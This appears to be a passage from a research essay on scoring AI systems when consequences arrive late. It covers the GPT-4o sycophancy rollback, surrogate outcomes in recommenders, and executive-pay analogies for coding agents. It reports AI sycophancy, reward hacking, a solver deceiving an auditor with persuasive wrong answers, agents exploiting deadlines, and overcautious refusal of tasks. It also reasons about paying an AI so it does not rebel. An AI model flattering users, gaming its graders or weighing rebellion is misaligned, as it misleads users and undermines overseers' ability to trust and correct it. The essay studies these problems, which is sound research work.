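An unexpected loss of access can help researchers address both self-selection and changing products. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off all customers from the model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 percentage points lower on a coding benchmark. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who never used Fable 5.

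With access to Fable 5, developers merged 1.4 percentage points more of their pull requests within seven days, though the data were compatible with anything from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 4.3. The group was already merging 93% of its pull requests before Fable 5's release, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers who wrote them had merged 95% themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. A merge therefore often meant only that the developer was satisfied with their own code.

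Hua's title claims more than the merge rate can support, because a better model might let people attempt harder tasks or write code that lasts longer without changing that rate. The suspension allowed a better comparison than the other studies had, but was too short to show long-term effects.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Chatbots have a similar problem, because users can rate an answer before they know its consequences. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

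OpenAI gave two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

In its second, more detailed account, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

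The model did well in OpenAI's pre-release tests. A small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but OpenAI judged this partly by their thumbs-up ratings, which repeated part of the mistake made in training. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

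Afterwards, the company added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said problems such as deception or unreliability could now block a release even when user tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to its testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some models early. Its detailed list of changes didn't include asking users weeks later whether the advice had helped them.

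The case is good evidence that immediate approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence about outcomes that take a long time to appear. OpenAI recognised the problem within three days of starting the release, so a better test might have caught it without waiting for long-term results. Slower harms, such as someone's bad decision based on the model's advice, would have been harder to find. Once everyone had the new version, OpenAI also had no users on the old one for comparison.

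### Asking again two days later

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking users to rate advice again after they have had a chance to act on it. Its browser extension, BITE, asks for a first rating after a conversation on a topic such as travel or shopping. If the user later opens an email, such as a hotel booking, that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, BITE asks for a second rating. It also asks permission to share the user's browsing history from the time in between.

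In an early test of the method, eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the answer changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. The average fall was 0.38 points on a five-point scale. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy was no longer in force.

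Of the five qualities, only trust showed a statistically significant average change, and it was barely significant. The sample was so small that one or two people could account for much of the change. No comparison group gave a second rating without new information, so some of the fall could come from being asked to think again. Homework made up 69% of the conversations, and an email was only a rough sign that someone had acted on the advice.

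Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't use the ratings to train a model. Their feedback came from people's real lives, while the hindsight feedback in the shopping experiments came from simulated outcomes. That makes it more realistic but much slower to collect, and two days is still too short to judge career advice.

### Forecasting results that are months away

Companies that recommend music, films or podcasts have faced this delay for longer. A podcast service may care most about how much someone listens over the next six months, but it can't wait six months after every recommendation before improving the next one. Instead, it can learn from past listeners which early behaviour predicts later listening, then tune its recommendations to increase predicted listening.

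Economists call such an early measurement a surrogate outcome. In a 2019 working paper, Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang showed how to combine several of them into one forecast. If $S$ stands for the early measures and $Y$ for the late outcome, the forecast for someone whose early measures are $s$ is

$$h(s) = E[Y \mid S=s]$$

Researchers estimate $h$ from people whose late outcomes they already know. They then run a short randomised test of a new version and compare the average forecast in the two groups:

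$$E[h(S)\mid \text{new version}] - E[h(S)\mid \text{old version}]$$

The difference equals the true long-term effect only if the new version affects the late outcome entirely through the early measures, so that two people with the same early measures have the same expected outcome whichever version they used. The link between the early measures and the late outcome must also be the same in the test as in the older data. Athey and her co-authors applied the method to a job training programme in California and found that a year and a half of employment data would have been enough to estimate its effect over nine years.

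Training a system to raise the early measure can break the first condition. Suppose a podcast service knows that listeners who finish the first episode of a new show go on to listen for an average of 20 hours over six months, and that the others listen for 4. Its current recommender gets 30% of people to finish. A second recommender finds shows that suit people better. A third learns to maximise finished episodes by choosing very short ones, which many people finish without much interest in the show:

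| Recommender | Finish the first episode | Later listening by those who finish | Forecast average | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 30% | 20 hours | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours |
| Better-suited shows | 40% | 20 hours | 10.4 hours | 10.4 hours |
| Most finished episodes | 60% | 8 hours | 13.6 hours | 6.4 hours |

The forecast ranks the third recommender first, although it's the worst of the three. Finishing an episode was a good sign of interest until the service began rewarding it. The service could add another early measure, such as whether people start a second episode, but the recommender might then learn to raise that too.

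Forecasts of this kind can still work well in practice. In 2023, Lucas Maystre, Daniel Russo and Yu Zhao described a podcast recommender at Spotify that serves hundreds of millions of people and optimises for listening over several months. In randomised tests, it produced substantially better long-term results than the usual approach of optimising for short-term measures.

The same year, researchers at Netflix checked forecasts against real results from 200 past tests. Forecasts from the first 14 days led to the same statistical conclusion as the actual results after 63 days about 95% of the time. But they missed between a fifth and just over a third of the improvements that the full results would have supported. In 2024, Yuta Saito and colleagues proposed a method to relax the condition by allowing a recommender to affect the late outcome in ways the early measures don't capture. It gave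 more accurate estimates on data from a music streaming service.

All these methods need some real long-term results to check their forecasts against. To get them, a company has to keep a random group of users on an old version for months, even if it thinks the new one is better. By the time the results arrive, the company may have replaced both versions.

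## How far the evidence on executive pay applies to AI agents

One way boards account for the time it takes to see the results of executives' decisions is to delay part of their pay. Whether a similar delay would also help with AI agents depends on which parts of an executive's situation an agent shares.

### Knowing the payday

An executive can plan for a vesting date years ahead, but training can change a model's behaviour even if the model has no such foresight. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) say a model has an incentive to do something if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

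Some trained agents exploit a known deadline. The hopping robot trained by Pardo and colleagues, for example, made a final leap as its time ran out. A developer could check whether a coding agent does something similar by moving a visible deadline during a test that doesn't affect training. If careless repairs became more common just before the new deadline, the deadline would be influencing the agent much as a payday can influence an executive. If their rate didn't change, a learned habit would better explain them.

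Promising a reward to a model that has already been trained seems to do little. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran two models on 60 tasks, for a total of 240 runs, and found that incentive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Changing the resources the agents worked with raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Su treats these resources as a kind of pay, but extra computing would help even an agent that did not respond to incentives.

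Models can learn to respond to payment if training rewards them for it. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) trained agents built on small models to respond to a contract that gives them a share of the result. A simulated employer then tried 21 shares over 3,000 episodes and settled on one close to the theoretical best. The developer created this response to pay through training, whereas a board can assume an executive already wants money.

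### Cashing out at the end of every episode

An agent that earns its whole reward when it submits a repair is like an executive who sells all their shares at once. In both cases $w = 1$ in the earlier inequality, so no later loss can outweigh a present gain.

The closest evidence on pay comes from the accounting change that led companies to remove vesting periods. That change had larger effects than ordinary vesting dates. The comparison suggests the direction of the pressure on an agent but not its size. Measuring the size would require a training experiment that varies the delay before evaluation.

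An executive's unvested shares restrain her because they lose value if she damages the company. A coding agent's nearest counterpart is the habits it learned from human code. These habits can protect maintainers, but they don't become stronger when more is at stake, and training can erode them.

A personal AI agent that keeps its memory and accounts for months could have something closer to a long-term stake in its work. Su proposes making its permissions and computing budget depend on its verified record. In Su's model, an agent that expects to continue gives more weight to later results, while replacing it reduces that weight to zero. The evidence for this comes from theory and from a simulation that assumes how agents respond to incentives. A test could give identical agents the same work but, for only some of them, make keeping their permissions depend on whether the work held up. It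 would then measure whether those agents took more care without further training.

### A score that allows for the trick

Training that compares attempts with their average can produce the trap in Stein's model, where managers keep inflating earnings although nobody is fooled.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts and a grader gives each a score of 0.7, of which 0.2 comes from confident comments that don't improve the code. Subtracting the average cancels the inflation, so no attempt gains from it. If one attempt leaves out the comments and scores 0.5, the average falls to 0.68 and the standard deviation is 0.06. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation then gives that attempt a value of −3 and the other nine +0.33. Training makes the attempt without the comments less likely, much as investors mark down a manager who stops inflating earnings.

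A share price partly reflects investors' forecasts of a company's later years, and investors who forecast badly lose money. Software tests include no forecast of how an AI agent's work will turn out. An overseer's rating does, but she may never learn that she was wrong. Comparing her ratings with the results a few months later would show whether they predict those results, as a share price is supposed to.

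Developers can inspect their performance measures more easily than boards can. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 result that people shift effort towards the tasks their employer measures, and argues that the structure of an AI system's performance measure is unusually transparent. A developer can read her own tests and list what they ignore before training starts, whereas a board can only guess how investors will react to a research cut.

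### Impatience, risk and dismissal

Deferring pay costs a company more if the executive is impatient. In training, the developer chooses the discount factor, and for language-model agents it is often set at or near 1. Models do give impatient answers to questions about money, but these may only imitate people. In a transcript from Mazyaki and colleagues, a model explained its choice by saying that it had no use for money and had estimated a discount rate common among humans. This explanation is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. A preference that stayed stable across different tasks, including ones that don't mention money, would be better evidence.

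Risk aversion is the other reason that executives want extra pay for waiting. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, so a developer doesn't have to compensate a model for uncertainty in its reward. But she does have to run more episodes, because a model learns more slowly from a noisier reward.

Developers can also train a model to be risk-averse. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends aiming for a utility function of the form

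$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars and $\alpha$ sets how cautious it is. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a coin flip for $100 is worth about $38 to it. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote a description of such a character and trained four open models to answer as they would with the description in front of them. All four became more risk-averse, although the two Gemma models took on the character much more readily than the two Qwen models.

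As a side effect, the training made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards on a standard questionnaire. These stated preferences may not carry over to real work, but a developer who trains an agent to avoid dangerous gambles should check whether it has also become less patient.

Fear of dismissal can make an executive chase early results. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study a related problem in agents that have to stop when their resources run out. The threat of stopping can make an agent take more or less risk than its owner wants, because the owner doesn't face the same limit.

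A developer could recreate Laux's problem by accident. Suppose she scores repairs after 30 days but, to save money, abandons any that look poor after one day. The agent must pass both checks to earn the 30-day reward, so training favours work that looks good on the first day. She could measure the effect by varying the first check while keeping the 30-day score the same.

### Agents without self-interest

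Some objections apply to the whole comparison between agents and executives. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that equity plans "cannot be readily applied" to AI agents, because such plans work through self-interest, which agents arguably lack. Giving agents self-interest could make things worse. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's point that a program concerned with its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. Kolt adds that agents often do harm through incompetence, as when a customer service agent misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation.

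He is right that granting shares to today's coding agents would probably achieve nothing, and Su's result with prompts suggests the same. The benchmarks also support his point about competence, since delaying payment wouldn't enable an agent to solve the many tasks it fails outright.

But a score can change a model that has no self-interest, so the timing of scores may still matter even if the objection to equity plans is right. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, also holds that AI agents have no inherent values, but he finds other sources of conflict in badly specified objectives and in behaviour that people can't observe or check. Competence can also depend partly on scoring. An agent may be bad at writing code that others can extend because no score ever depended on that skill.

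Forethought would go further and pay AI systems, which would lose all future payments if they rebelled. Suppose an AI with $\alpha$ at 0.01 believes that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that people have a 51% chance of keeping their promise. It then prefers cooperation if the promised payment $x$ satisfies

$$0.51\left(1-e^{-0.01x}\right) > 0.50$$

which holds for any payment above roughly $393. A risk-neutral AI would demand nearly everything it could seize. The small sum is Forethought's answer to the worry that payments would give a misaligned AI dangerous resources. The proposal is untested as a safeguard, and it needs a model with fairly stable preferences. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that researchers disagree about how coherent models' goals are, if they have any.

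Pay can also influence the companies that provide AI agents. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) acknowledges that treating AI agents as if they maximised money partly confuses the agents with their providers. A customer could hold back part of a provider's fee for a year and pay it only if the repairs had caused no problems. The evidence on executives applies more directly to this arrangement, because the people who run the provider know the payment date and can change how they train the agent.

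Customers usually can't retrain the agent themselves. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an owner in this position, who knows what her agent's score rewards but can't change it. The agent may use computing power to pass evaluations instead of delivering the software she wanted. She can either give it less work or pay for checks.

### The reward function as an incomplete contract

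In 2019, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared a reward function to an incomplete contract, one that doesn't cover every situation. Reward hacking then resembles exploiting a gap in the contract. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the idea to language models. Nobody can write a complete contract for a language model, because it would need the right reward for every possible response to every input.

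People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill many of the gaps. A builder can't hand over a house with the doors nailed shut, even if the contract never mentions doors. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can infer such unwritten terms.

This describes the date repair well, because the reward covers the tests but not how hard it will be for the next person to add a format. A developer can write some of the missing terms into the instructions, as Orlanski and colleagues did with their list of bad coding habits.

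The comparison is less helpful for understanding delay. The developer of the coding agent may know that maintenance matters but leave it out of the score because it hasn't happened yet. More detailed terms wouldn't give her information about how maintenance will turn out. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) also describes the 2019 account as mostly conceptual and offers a mathematical model of the developer and the agent instead.

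Boards partly solve the problem of incomplete contracts by paying executives in shares. A share price can reflect a lost customer, a lawsuit or a failed product even if the contract mentions none of them. Developers of AI agents have no comparable measure that covers consequences they didn't anticipate. This is probably the largest gap in the analogy, because waiting longer to score an agent improves the score only if it can reflect what happens in the meantime.

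### Five ways to make later consequences count

A developer can lengthen the evaluation window by running the agent for longer or by waiting before scoring its finished work. She can also use a forecast, check some work later, or penalise severe losses.

| Design | Closest evidence | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer episodes | Longer examples helped the agent that Dang and colleagues trained by imitation; no test of later harm | More computing and noisier scores | The agent can prepare a reward hack many steps ahead |
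| Delayed score | Studies of executives; untested on language-model agents | Slower learning | Other people's work affects the score, and slower harms still escape it |
| Overseer's forecast | Experiments with MONA and, using simulated outcomes, RLHS | The overseer's time, and good strategies she doesn't recognise | She misses a harm, or the agent learns to impress her |
| Later checks at unannounced times | Agarwal and colleagues tested immediate checks; later ones are untested | Labour or computing for each check | Checks are too rare, or the checker stops looking |
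| Penalty for rare, severe losses | Studies of executives' pensions; untested on language-model agents | Useful work that the agent refuses | The losses are too rare for training to learn from |

The forecast has the best experimental support, and in small tests it reduced the behaviour it was meant to prevent. But it has to predict the harm, whereas the other four designs can in principle penalise a harm that nobody foresaw, if someone notices it in time.

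### What a 30-day wait costs

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two training methods produces better repairs. If the true difference between them is $\Delta$ and the scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of episodes she needs for each method is about

$$n = 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from testing at the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the difference is half a standard deviation, she needs about 63 episodes for each method.

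Now she scores each repair over 30 days instead of one. Other programmers change the project, customers ask for new features and servers fail. If each day adds the same amount of independent noise, the variance is 30 times as large, and she needs about 1,880 episodes per method to detect a difference of the same size. The episodes can run at the same time, but each takes 30 days, so the comparison uses roughly 900 times as many days of observation.

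Longer evaluation windows also slow learning. A developer who waits for scores before each update to the model can make 365 updates a year if the scores take a day, but only about 12 if they take 30 days. She could still update every day using scores from a month earlier, but those scores would be for attempts by an older version of the model.

The calculation assumes that the difference between the methods doesn't grow over time, which puts the longer window at a disadvantage. If one method saves maintainers the same amount of time every day, the total saving after 30 days is 30 times as large as after one day, and the comparison needs only two or three episodes for each method. The two windows need equal numbers of episodes if the difference grows by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30. One-day episodes also can't reveal a problem that starts on day 20, however many are run.

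A longer evaluation window is most useful where harms appear late and accumulate, and least useful where other events soon make them hard to detect. A developer doesn't have to apply it to every task. She could train the agent on an overseer's forecasts and follow a random sample of its repairs for a month to see where the forecasts are wrong, much as streaming companies check early measures against later results.

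### Unannounced checks

An agent or executive who knows the scoring date can prepare for it. Choosing the date at random prevents this, but helps only if the agent could otherwise have predicted the date.

When checks are rare, the penalty for a detected fault must be large. Suppose a developer rechecks 5% of an agent's repairs, each on a random day in the next 90, and a shortcut causes a fault that becomes visible on day 30. Two thirds of the rechecks happen late enough to find the fault, so she catches about 3.3% of such faults. For training to discourage the shortcut on average, the penalty must be at least 30 times what the agent gains from it.

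Agarwal and colleagues use a mathematical model to describe a drawback of larger penalties. In the model, training rewards both a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that decides whether to check the answers. Suppose the solver gains 0.2 from a persuasive wrong answer and loses 1 if the auditor catches it. The solver then does better by being honest if the auditor checks more than 20% of answers. If the penalty is 2, the threshold falls to 10%.

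The auditor earns 1 for catching a wrong answer, loses 0.5 for flagging a right one and loses 0.1 for each check, so it benefits from checking only when fewer than 60% of answers are honest. When neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the solver is therefore honest 60% of the time. Doubling the solver's penalty halves how often the auditor checks but doesn't change how often the solver is honest.

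Training doesn't necessarily settle at that point, so the researchers adjusted both sets of rewards during training. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced made-up answers to programming problems by up to 52%. The auditor checked each answer immediately, so the result supports rewarding the auditor carefully but is weak evidence about checks made weeks later.

### A penalty in place of a pension

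An executive's pension makes her wary of bankruptcy even if no company of hers has ever failed, but a model trained only on its scores can't learn from a loss that never occurs in training. If an agent destroys a customer's database once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of containing no such loss. In that case the penalty has no effect on the model, however large it is. The developer would have to simulate such losses often enough for the penalty to affect training.

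Edmans and Liu's work on pensions suggests making an agent's penalty proportional to the damage it causes. A fixed penalty would give an agent that had already deleted one database table no further reason to spare the others. Similarly, once an executive has lost a bonus that depended on the firm staying solvent, the bonus gives them no reason to preserve what creditors can recover.

Too large a penalty could make an agent overcautious, just as too large a pension can make an executive too cautious. It might refuse every task that involves a live database. A developer would need to test for this with risks that the agent ought to accept. Dhoot and colleagues included gambles in their tests that were close to the point where the character they intended the model to have would be indifferent, and the largest Gemma model was too cautious on every one of these.
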